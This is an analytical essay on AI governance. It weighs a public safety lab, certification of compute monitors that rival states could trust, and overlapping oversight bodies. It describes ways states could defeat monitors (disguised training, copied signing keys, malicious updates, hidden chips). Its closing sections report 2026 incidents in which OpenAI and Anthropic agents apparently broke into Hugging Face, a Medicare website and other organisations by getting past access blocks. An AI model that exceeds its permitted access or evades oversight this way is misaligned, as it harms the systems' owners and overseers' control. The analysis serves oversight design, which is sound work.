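Companies have too little reason to pay for safety research that helps their competitors just as much. A public lab could do this research and publish it. Examples in the CERN for AI blueprint include tools for understanding what happens inside a model, designs with mathematical limits on what a model can do, and tamper-resistant hardware that helps verify how people use AI chips. Much of this work could use open-weight models, so the lab would not need a frontier model of its own. Its staff could also advise a regulator without a product to defend.

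A public lab's safety research could add to the danger, because research that makes AI easier to control can also make it more useful. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped OpenAI turn its earlier language models into ChatGPT. The lab might also give companies an excuse to spend less on safety themselves. Neither problem is a good reason to do no public research, but the lab would need a policy on which results to share and with whom.

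Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that a research centre like CERN would work better if it were run by technologically advanced states with similar values rather than by the UN, because a few countries and companies have most of the expertise. He would also consider a consortium of companies and research institutions, with money from host governments. A consortium might give researchers better access to frontier models, but the companies would then help decide which of their own problems the lab studied.

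### CERN and Intelsat as models

CERN is a good precedent for sharing costs. Its members must fund it for at least seven years before they can leave, so its scientists can plan large experiments. An open laboratory also spreads knowledge well. For example, a scientist at CERN invented the World Wide Web in 1989 to help physicists share information.

But CERN has no private competitor that builds better colliders and hires away its staff. Its equipment stays useful for much longer than AI chips do, and publishing its discoveries doesn't help anyone attack infrastructure such as power grids. The comparison therefore works well for a public lab that does safety research, partly for one that follows the leading AI companies, and badly for one that tries to lead.

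Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, resembles a leading AI lab more closely because satellites had both commercial and strategic value. MacAskill and Hadshar describe its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Congress passed the founding law in August 1962. The United States and its allies signed interim agreements two years later, and Intelsat reached every continent by 1969. The negotiators moved quickly by including only a few countries at first and leaving difficult questions to a permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973.

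Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country would use the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and could not fall below 50.5 percent under the interim agreements, but 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent from its partners. The permanent treaty later capped the American share at 40 percent. The US government could have built a system alone, but it chose partners because it wanted to win support in poorer countries and because the likely alternative was a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T that would have served mainly rich countries.

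This is encouraging for an AI project between the United States and close allies. Allies may even have a stronger position now, since the best AI chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. That could get them better terms, but harder bargaining might also slow the talks.

But satellites were much safer to share than advanced AI. A spy could not copy a satellite, and armed forces kept separate systems for their secrets. Governments had also paid for much of the early technology, while private companies own most AI chips. The Soviet Union had little need for an international satellite network, because most of its long-distance communications were domestic, and its rival system, launched in 1971, remained small. China has a much stronger reason to compete in AI, so we can learn little from Intelsat's success about whether a Western AI project could avoid a race.

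### A share for countries that hold back

MacAskill's plan would also reward countries outside the project for agreeing not to train frontier models. They would get cheap access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10 percent stake, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

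Suppose the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, and 190 countries qualified. A country of 10 million people would receive a little over $300 million a year for giving up training runs it probably could not have afforded anyway. China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would receive nearly $9 billion, which is very little for a country with a $20 trillion economy and its own AI industry. China could buy a larger stake, but to give up its training runs, it would have to care about safety, or about losing trade, far more than about the free shares.

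### Testing each kind before paying for it

Governments could test the value of a safety lab at modest cost by giving equal funding to a new lab and a group of university teams. After three years, an outside panel would assess which methods AI companies had adopted from each, and whether those methods had made models safer or mainly more capable. If the university teams did as well as the lab, a new institution would add little.

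In a follower country, a few public agencies could do the same work for a year with a commercial model, an adapted open-weight model and a model trained by a public lab. They would compare quality and cost, partly with tests that no developer had seen. If the adapted model did nearly as well as the commercial one, the government would need a good engineering team more than a giant data centre. It would have a better reason to train its own model if the adapted one had serious hidden faults, or if companies stopped publishing their weights. The agencies could also switch off the commercial model for a week without warning to see whether the public one was a usable substitute.

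A leading public lab is much harder to test, because it would affect the race only once it was close to the front. A smaller pilot could show whether member states would share staff and computing, but not how competitors would react to a larger project. Governments could learn part of this before spending most of the money by asking the leading companies to sign contracts to stop their own frontier training on the day the lab reached a certain size, and asking China what it would do in return. If the companies signed and China accepted similar limits, there would be good reason to expect less racing, but if the companies refused, the lab would open as one more competitor.

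## Could rival states trust certified oversight equipment?

If China agreed to limit its frontier training, neither it nor its rivals would trust a monitor that the other side had certified, as with states A and B in the earlier example. Governments already certify a lot of security equipment, mostly for buyers on good terms with one another. Their methods show what a certificate can establish and where rivals would need more.

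### How a product gets its certificate

Several organisations usually share the work of certifying a product. A standards body writes the standard, which lists what the product must do and how to test it. The manufacturer hires a laboratory to run the tests, and the certifier reads the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditor checks that the laboratory is competent. If the manufacturer later changes the product, the laboratory and the certifier must decide how much of it to re-examine.

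FIPS 140-3 is the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data or sign messages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it and runs the certification programme with a Canadian agency. The testing laboratory pays a fee before NIST reviews its report, and NIST, the laboratory or the manufacturer may cause any later delay, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Certificates stay active for five years. Federal agencies can't easily ignore the scheme, because NIST regards uncertified encryption as no protection, according to its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program CMVP*.

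In September 2026, all remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list, on a timetable set out in NIST (2019). A product can therefore lose its active certificate even if nobody has found a fault in it.

Common Criteria, an international standard, covers many more kinds of product, from smart cards to operating systems. It has seven levels. At a higher level, the laboratory has examined the product more thoroughly, but the product isn't necessarily more secure.

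### Where mutual recognition stops

Members of the Common Criteria arrangement accept one another's certificates without repeating the tests. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, a guide from the standard's users' forum, lists 28 members, including the United States, Israel and Qatar. Some members are rivals. On paper, for example, Pakistan recognises certificates that India issues. But China and Russia are not on the list, and both run their own certification schemes.

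Recognition also stops at a fairly low level, so it covers low-stakes products better than high-stakes ones. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, it covers levels 1 and 2, or up to level 4 if the product meets requirements written by an approved international group for that type of product. If a French laboratory spends a year examining a device at level 6 and no such requirements exist, Canada only has to treat the certificate as level 2. A monitor that had to withstand a rival's intelligence agencies would need far more scrutiny than that.

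China would have another reason to refuse an American certificate, because the NSA, which runs the American scheme, also spies on China. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* gives the scheme's address as Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters.

The European Union has moved towards private certifiers. Its national bodies could not issue new certificates after 27 February 2026, according to FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, and private companies now issue them instead. A private certifier might look more neutral than an intelligence agency, but its home government can still pressure it, and the manufacturers it judges pay it, much as developers pay AI auditors.

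### Following one monitor from design to updates

Suppose states A and B commission a monitor that reports how many operations a data centre uses for training. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that prohibited computing leaves no distinctive physical trace for an inspector to find, so the monitor has to observe the chips while they work.

Designers of oversight equipment could start with counters that the chips already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 chip counts operations and memory use, but its makers added these counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist cheating. A more ambitious design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. A chip with 80 billion transistors has room for these blocks, which would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 percent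 of the total.

A certifier could confirm that the design counts operations correctly. It would be harder to confirm that the operations were used for training, because answering customers' questions uses the same chips and much of the same arithmetic. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates. But A and B only care about the case where the operator disguises the work, and nobody has systematically tested the software in that case.

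The certifier would also need a standard to certify against, and there is none yet for tamper protection suited to AI chips. A and B would have to agree on one, and each would try to make it address its own worries.

A certificate for the monitor's design doesn't prove that the factory followed that design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture. It recommends several layers of checks and suggests that neutral outside authorities carry them out. These proposals, from people with no stake in Guerreschi's plan, give some support for having a separate certifier.

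Random sampling would help with the disagreement over whether to seal the monitor or let B take it apart. Suppose the factory delivers 1,000 monitors to B. B's engineers pick some at random and dismantle them to look for spying features, then install the rest under seal. Later, A's engineers remove ten at random from B's racks and open them. If B has altered half of the monitors to hide half of its training, A's engineers have a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one altered monitor, provided they can recognise the alteration. If B has altered only one, they will probably miss it, but B can't hide much of its training by altering one monitor.

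Examiners who opened a sample of ten monitors would miss a fault that every monitor shares, because all ten would match the design. A clever opponent would therefore attack the design, the signing keys or the updates.

The certificate also depends on B installing the monitor properly. Seals and cameras can show whether anyone has opened the case or moved a cable. Ansari thinks governments should follow the IAEA in aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, because no device can stop every attempt. This seems right for a treaty, where a broken seal would at least give A a reason to demand an explanation.

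Even a perfect monitor measures only the chips attached to it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. If a tenth of the chips attributed to China were in an undeclared building, they could reach the limit of 10^26 operations in about ten days at the speed assumed earlier, while every certified monitor gave a truthful reading. The certifier could do nothing about this, so A would need intelligence agencies, whistleblowers or records of chip sales to find them.

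Once the monitor is running, A relies on attestation, a signed statement from the monitor about its hardware and software. A sends a random number so that B can't replay an old answer. The monitor computes a short fingerprint of its software, then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint, the random number and the latest reading. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the certifier approved. Companies already use simpler versions of attestation. Google remotely checks that chips in its data centres haven't been compromised, and some video games check players' computers for cheating, according to CNAS (2024), an American security think tank.

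A certificate can cover how a monitor stores its key and signs its readings, but not whether somebody copied the key before delivery. Anyone with a copy could sign false readings. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the security of commercial trusted hardware, including some certified products.

Updates are the most awkward step. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a page from a company that sells security software, explains that a FIPS certificate has to match the exact version of the software in use. If the monitor needs an update every three months and certification takes six, the certified version will always be out of date. A quicker procedure for small changes would help, but saboteurs could use it too by keeping their malicious changes small.

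A and B could require both signatures on every update, but B might then refuse to sign a repair for a weakness it was exploiting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off AI chips whenever monitoring was inadequate. Under that rule, B would lose the use of its chips if it blocked the repair. But A could then shut down B's data centres by claiming to have found a fault, so somebody other than A would have to decide whether the fault was real. A neutral certifier is perhaps most useful for this decision, since it is the one A and B are least able to make together.

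### Guarantees built into the chip

The most developed proposal for this kind of equipment is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for ARIA, a British government research agency, describes the design. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that would monitor everything going into and out of the chip. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently.

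The processors could combine their records across thousands of chips and sign a statement that a model's training took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model. They could also enforce rules, for example by halting a large training run that has no licence. A group of states might have to approve any change to those rules.

Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG devices to serve as the trusted third party that rival states can't find among existing institutions. But somebody still has to establish that the devices can be trusted. The plan includes an international body, open designs, laboratories that take sample devices apart, and close supervision of the factories. So FlexHEGs would mainly change what a certifier examines, rather than remove the need for one.

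Nobody has yet shown a complete flexHEG that could withstand a hostile state. Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical security and sophisticated verification to take several years, and accept that early versions might have to be less secure. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and deploying enough chips another four years. If leading chip companies started in January 2027, enough chips would be deployed some time between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

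Adding a secure processor and an enclosure to existing chips should be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the lead time at one to three years and says a monitoring processor doesn't need to be nearly as fast as an AI chip. A new University of Oxford laboratory for this kind of hardware expects to publish its first design profile in late 2026 and to support working demonstrations later, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*.

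Another design is meant to avoid relying on any processor that both sides have to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record a fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Simple optical parts would split the light in the cables so that each state could monitor the device with equipment it had chosen itself. An inspector could later ask the operator to produce the data behind a particular fingerprint and show that it came from permitted work.

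This looks like a promising way to simplify the problem, because a piece of glass that splits light is much easier to examine than a processor. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure that no other cable left the building. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but so far they have only a design.

In the meantime governments could use older methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six separate layers of checking. Three of them rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work) and could start with little preparation. States could probably still cheat the technical layers until engineers had solved several research problems and hostile testers had attacked the results.

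### What a clean review is worth

Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the monitor's design contains a hidden defect that B could exploit. If reviewers examine the design and find no defect, how much should A lower its estimate?

Imagine 1,000 such designs, 200 of them defective. A review that catches half of the defects rejects 100 designs and passes the other 900, of which 100 are defective. The chance of a defect after a clean review is therefore 100/900, or about 11 percent. If the review catches 90 percent, it passes 820 designs with 20 defective ones among them, or about 2.4 percent. In general, if *p* is the suspicion before the review and *c* is the share of defects it catches, the suspicion afterwards is

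*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)].

This assumes that the reviewers never reject a sound design, that they report honestly, and that *c* is correct for the kind of defect B would plant.

| A's suspicion before the review | After a clean review that catches 50% | After one that catches 90% | After one that catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
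| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Friendly states could be satisfied with a review that rivals would find nearly worthless. If a state initially sees a 5 percent chance that the equipment has a defect, a mediocre review that finds nothing lowers its estimate to 2.6 percent. A state that starts at 50 percent needs reviewers who catch about 97 percent of defects to get that low.

The reviewers' honesty matters as much as their skill. Suppose honest reviewers would catch every defect, but A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B controls the reviewers and that they would approve anything. If B is no more likely to plant a defect when it controls them, their approval lowers A's suspicion only from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, the same as if honest reviewers missed one defect in ten. In practice B would be more likely to plant one, so the true figure would be higher. Only more independent reviewers,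 not better laboratories, can lower it, which is why the certifier's governance matters so much.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and Crypto AG

Two scandals show how badly the assumptions can fail. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating the unpredictable numbers computers need for secret keys. NIST, with the NSA's help, published it in a standard in 2006. The following year two Microsoft researchers warned that its designers could have kept a hidden way of predicting the numbers, but NIST left it in the standard. In 2013 newspapers reported that documents Edward Snowden had leaked pointed to sabotage by the NSA. NIST then told people to stop using the method and began removing it from the standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had also paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

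Products that used the method could still earn FIPS certificates, because the laboratories' job was to check whether a product followed the standard, and these products did. For this defect, *c* was close to zero however carefully the laboratories worked. NIST had depended on the NSA for expertise, although the NSA's job was to break other people's codes as well as to protect American ones.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it and rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued until 2018. Journalists from the Washington Post and German and Swiss television revealed the operation in 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about it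 since 1993.

Many customers trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral, but the Soviet Union and China distrusted it and never bought its machines. Governments like these would be the hardest to persuade to trust an AI monitor, and they would remember that their suspicion had been correct. Basing the certifier in Geneva would do little to reassure them.

Open designs would have helped Crypto AG's customers, who could not properly inspect what they were buying. Dual_EC_DRBG's design was open, so outsiders spotted the danger within about a year, but the institution that could have withdrawn the method then did nothing for six years. A certifier for AI monitors would therefore need a rule requiring it to answer credible warnings within a fixed time, and perhaps to suspend the certificate until it had.

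### The NSA's warning of December 2026

A monitor that is secure when certified might not stay secure. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of American national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. It highlighted firmware signatures, which let a device check that an update is genuine, and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys on which a device's other security depends. The compute monitor would rely on both, and the agency said in a statement quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) that both may be difficult to change during a device's lifetime.

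Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). Experts said it fell far short of breaking either standard. An American official said that the NSA was responding to a different discovery, and that AI companies had privately reported unknown weaknesses in current encryption (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). The official would not name the companies. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other bodies said that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

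It is hard to know how worried to be without the details. But a treaty might last ten years or more, and AI seems to be making it harder to predict how long any particular encryption method will stay secure. The NSA wants buyers to insist on cryptographic agility, which NIST defines as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping a system secure and running. An agile monitor would avoid the cost of replacing equipment in every data centre. But it would also give attackers another target, because whoever controlled the update process could replace the algorithms that the monitor's security depends on.

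A and B would also have to agree on the signature algorithms. The NSA recommends NIST's, but Chinese officials might distrust those because of Dual_EC_DRBG and prefer the ones China began developing in 2025. The monitor could sign each reading twice, once with each country's method, so that B could forge a reading only by breaking both. This would take slightly more computing and give the reviewers more software to examine, but that seems worthwhile to avoid a deadlock over which algorithms to use.

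### The Trustless Computing principles

The Trustless Computing Association, which first proposed the certifier included in the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's scheme, set out its rules for such equipment in *Trustless Computing Paradigms* (2024). The rules start from the idea that users should not have to trust any person, company or technology that nobody has checked. Anyone could inspect the designs of all critical hardware and software without signing a secrecy agreement. Experts would review each part extensively relative to its complexity, giving designers a strong reason to remove features. The certifier's statutes would protect it from pressure by powerful states.

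The rules also cover the factory, where technicians and five trained "citizen-witnesses" would watch the six to eight most critical phases of chip production. This might require older factories with simpler processes, which couldn't make a competitive AI chip but might be good enough for a monitoring device.

Simplicity is probably the best of these principles, because reviewers catch a larger share of the defects in simpler equipment. The witnesses would add less. They could notice a technician swapping trays of chips, but would probably miss a subtle change in a design file. Their presence would mainly make it harder to bribe or threaten everyone in the room.

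Under the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's neutrality rule, the United States and China can join only together. For the certifier, the initiative would add Israel to that rule, so Israel could keep the other two out by not joining, even if both wanted to join.

### Access for the courts

The most disputed principle is lawful access, which would let authorities read protected data when a court allows it. The Association worries that criminals would also want its phones for diplomats and officials, because they would be extremely hard to hack. Providers would therefore split users' keys into parts and store them in secure rooms in at least three countries, at least one of them from a different military or intelligence alliance. Nobody could enter a room without approval from at least five randomly chosen citizens. Those citizens and a lawyer would check local court orders, and a board of 15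 legal experts would judge requests from abroad.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) had set out the case against such schemes in *Keys Under Doormats*. Many secure systems delete each key soon after use so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. A system that keeps keys for the police loses some of that protection. Access features also make software more complicated, which creates new mistakes for attackers to find. Whoever stores the keys becomes a target for intelligence agencies. If one government can demand access, others will ask for it too, including some that would use it against journalists or opponents.

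The Association uses the title's metaphor to argue that the keys are already under the doormat, because powerful states secretly weaken all commercial technology when they have no legitimate way in. It says a carefully guarded front door would remove their reason for doing so. It also says that if the keys were split among countries, an attacker who seized one room would get only a third of what they needed.

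The divided keys are a reasonable answer to the worry about a single target, but they do not reduce complexity, and the rooms, juries and legal boards fit poorly with the Association's own preference for simple systems. The argument about motives is weaker still. The CIA bought Crypto AG to read foreign governments' messages without their knowledge, which a procedure for obtaining warrants would not have allowed. An intelligence agency would have the same reason to attack the new devices, and the built-in legal access would give it one more way to do so.

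Heads of state might also hesitate to use phones to negotiate a treaty if a foreign board could order someone to release the phones' keys. The dispute over lawful access hardly matters for compute monitors, though, because their readings go to both governments anyway and they hold no private messages for the police to read. A certifier could drop lawful access from the standard for monitors without losing anything.

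### A certifier that builds what it certifies

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative wants the same body to "develop and certify" devices, which brings back the conflict of interest that separating the regulator from the lab was meant to remove. A competitor who submitted a device could also reasonably fear a stricter examination than the body's own devices receive.

The overlap may go further in practice. The Trustless Computing Association's *Building Governance-Support Systems for Global AI Governance* reports that the Association applied in 2024 for a grant to design the architecture and governance of flexHEG systems, with its certification body as a core part of the project. One small group would then have influenced the principles, the design and the certificate.

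There is a fair argument for starting this way, since no company is likely to build a treaty monitor before there is a treaty, and a certifier with nothing to certify would learn very little. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban is a somewhat encouraging precedent. It oversees the construction of its monitoring stations and also certifies them. It has certified about 300 facilities, including some in the United States, Russia and China. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023 but kept its stations running.

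But governments can check the test-ban stations' readings against their own seismometers, so a bad certificate would soon cause embarrassment. State A has no independent instrument that can measure training inside state B's data centre. The conflict of interest in certifying equipment one has built is therefore more dangerous for an AI monitor, and a separate builder would be worth the extra trouble. The certifier could publish an open reference design at the start and leave manufacture and sales to others. Engineers from A and B could examine anything the certifier's own staff had designed.

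### A trial with planted defects

Governments could test most of this before signing a treaty. A referee would hold 40 identical monitors, and specialists from state A would secretly put defects in 20 of them. A neutral certifier and a joint team of engineers from both states, who knew nothing about the defects, would then examine the monitors separately. In a second round, state B's specialists would put defects in 20 of another 40 monitors.

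The results would replace the invented catch rates with measured but imprecise ones. If a team found 18 of 20 defects, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. If a state started with a suspicion of 20 percent, a clean review would then lower it to between about 0.3 and 7 percent. The referee should also count false alarms, since a team could find every defect by rejecting every monitor. The measured catch rate would probably be too high, because neither country's intelligence service would reveal its best methods in an exercise.

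The monitors would then spend a year in a small data centre in each country. The host would give the referee a sealed record of its training runs and try to make the monitors read too low. Before and after each stage, both governments would privately tell the referee how likely they thought a hidden defect was. They would also agree to a mildly painful consequence if the readings passed a limit, such as closing the host's data centre for a month. If a government accepted a closure because of a reading it disliked, that would be much better evidence of trust than any survey of its engineers.

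If the joint team found as many defects as the certifier and reassured both governments equally well, A and B could rely on joint inspections without a new agency. A separate certifier would be worth creating if it reassured the governments more, or settled disputes that the joint team could not. If both teams found nearly every defect but the governments still refused to act on the readings, better equipment would not help. A and B would have to choose a cruder rule that inspectors could check without understanding what the chips were doing, such as keeping a certain number of them switched off.

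## Would three bodies check one another or leave gaps?

If a monitor in state B reported too much training, the certifier would have to confirm that the device was working, and the regulator would have to order the data centre to close. If the data centre belonged to the public lab, all three bodies would be involved. They might catch one another's mistakes, or each might wait for another to act first.

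### When duplication helps

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlapping agencies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He argued that engineers duplicate parts on purpose, whereas administrative reformers usually treated duplication as waste. A car with two separate brake circuits can still stop if one leaks, so the braking system can be more reliable than any of its parts. He thought the American constitution, with its overlapping branches and levels of government, worked similarly.

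Suppose three bodies each examine every frontier model, and each misses 10 percent of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given dangerous model is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

More examiners also raise more false alarms. If each body wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe models, at least one of them will object to 27.1 percent. The result depends on how many bodies have to agree before a model is halted:

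| Who has to agree to a halt | Dangerous models missed | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| One body working alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Under the three-agency plan, only the regulator would judge whether a model was safe. The plan therefore lacks the duplicate judgments needed to let any two of the three agencies halt a model, though that rule looks like a good compromise. For the regulator to stop a dangerous training run at the lab, a certified monitor might have to record it, the lab's staff would have to pass on what they knew, and the regulator would have to understand it. If each step works 90 percent of the time, all three work for only 72.9 percent of dangerous runs, and the rest continue.

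Three bodies therefore make a job more reliable if each does the whole job, but less reliable if each does only one step. To get the benefit Landau describes, the plan would need some duplication. For example, the lab's safety staff could send their own assessment of each model directly to the regulator, and the certifier's engineers could report suspicious readings as well as faulty devices.

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave a different reason to divide the work. In their model, a regulator can learn damaging facts about a company and agree to hide them in return for a favour. Such bargains are harder to make when two regulators each know only some of the facts, because each has less to offer the company than a single regulator that knows everything, and neither is sure what the other might reveal.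 The benefit depends on the regulators not bargaining with the company together.

Dividing information among the bodies protects against capture in this model, but it also causes warnings to get lost. One solution is for the bodies to share information but make decisions separately. If each body had to put incident reports into a common register that none of them could edit alone, a company would gain little by persuading one official to keep quiet, and the other bodies would still get the warning.

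### What the three bodies would have in common

The figure of 0.1 percent assumes that the three examiners fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that there is a 5 percent chance of a common-cause failure, a single fault or pressure that defeats all three at once. The chance of missing a dangerous model is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1 percent, roughly 50 times as high. Adding a fourth examiner would reduce it only to 5.01 percent. Reducing the common-cause risk from 5 percent to 2 percent would bring it down to 2.1 percent, so it matters more to make the bodies independent than to add another one.

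Nobody has measured the common-cause risk for AI agencies, but the three-agency plan has several sources of it. One governing assembly, with votes weighted by population and GDP, would oversee all three bodies. A few large states that wanted a model released quickly could pressure the heads of all three in the same week. Shared funding could be another source. If the lab's profits paid for the regulator and the certifier, a delay that reduced those profits would cut their budgets too.

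The three bodies may also miss the same problems because they draw on the same small group of people who understand frontier models. An engineer who helped design a monitor at the certifier might later interpret its readings at the regulator, and would probably overlook the same weakness in both jobs.

The bodies might also rely on the same AI tools. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for misbehaviour, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). At one second per run, a person would need almost 32 years to review a billion, so any overseer would have to use software for most of the work. If all three bodies used one company's model, they would all miss any kind of misbehaviour that the model did not recognise.

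Even without a common fault, one body's work can weaken another's. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), by the political scientist Michael Ting, models agencies that choose how much effort to make and can leave the work to one another. In the model, duplication helps politicians most when none of the agencies shares their aims. If even one does, duplication helps less, and several agencies can achieve less than one would alone.

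With the earlier numbers, three careless examiners who each miss half of the dangerous models together miss 12.5 percent, which is worse than one careful examiner who misses 10 percent. Three examiners lose their advantage once each misses more than about 46 percent. That would take a large drop in effort, so Ting's argument is a stronger objection to duplicating a safety check that already works well than to duplicating a poor one. Requiring each body to record its judgement before it sees the others' would make it harder for any of them to copy the others or rely on them to do the work.

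### Ninety days in a fast industry

If the lab, the certifier and the regulator each took 30 days to review a model, one after another, the reviews would take 90 days, or almost 13 weeks. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time between changes in the lead on Epoch AI's capability index was about seven weeks. A model that led the index when its review began would therefore probably have lost the lead by the time it was released.

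If every developer under the regulator had to wait 90 days, the delay would hurt them mainly in competition with developers outside the regulator's reach, and it would give them a reason to lobby for exceptions. It would also give a company more time to use a powerful model internally before the public could see it.

The reviews would take only 30 days if they all ran at once, though in practice they would take as long as the slowest one. For example, reviews of 20, 30 and 45 days would take 95 days in sequence and 45 in parallel. But parallel reviews waste more work. If one body finds a serious fault on day ten and the developer retrains the model, the others may have to start again. The bodies also cannot build on one another's findings unless they share them during the reviews, and sharing makes their judgements less independent.

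The certifier could approve a type of monitor months in advance, so it wouldn't have to delay each release. Only the lab's tests and the regulator's review would remain, and those would take 60 days in sequence or 30 in parallel. The certifier would cause a delay mainly when a monitor needed an urgent repair.

### Hugging Face in July

Two incidents in 2026 show where warnings stopped being passed on. They also show what separate bodies would have had to tell one another, though neither incident involved a public lab or a separate certifier.

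The models that broke into Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI gives the main dates in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after that disclosure, and it told the public the next day.

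According to elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian la “negligencia” de los laboratorios de IA*, OpenAI employees had warned management weeks earlier that the company's agents were behaving dangerously, but management continued the experiments to avoid delaying its commercial plans. If that is right, the people who saw the danger and the people who could have stopped the experiments worked for the same company, so the problem was not a gap between agencies.

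This weakens the argument that a single authority would act faster on an engineer's warning. A separate regulator would have given the employees somewhere else to report, but it would have helped only if they had a legal right to report to it directly, without their managers' permission.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own models. It found that several had broken into three organisations, beginning as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Nobody had noticed for up to three months. If Anthropic had found the first breach in April and reported it to a body that warned other developers, OpenAI would at least have had a reason to check its own test environments before July.

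### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister's office

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes an older incident that OpenAI found in its own review after the July attack. An agent researching public spending on medicine got around the blocks on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor. But the case is useful because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

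The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't begin to deal with the email until the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

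Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it later that month.

| Stage | Length | What might have shortened it |
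|---|---|---|
| The breach until OpenAI documented it | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring of agents |
| OpenAI's record until its email to Services Australia | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| The email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days | A named contact who is always on duty |

Coordination between agencies was the problem inside the Australian government, but only about a tenth of the 92 days passed there. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI found the breach. A rule requiring developers to report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved about 26 days, but it would not have shortened those first 54.

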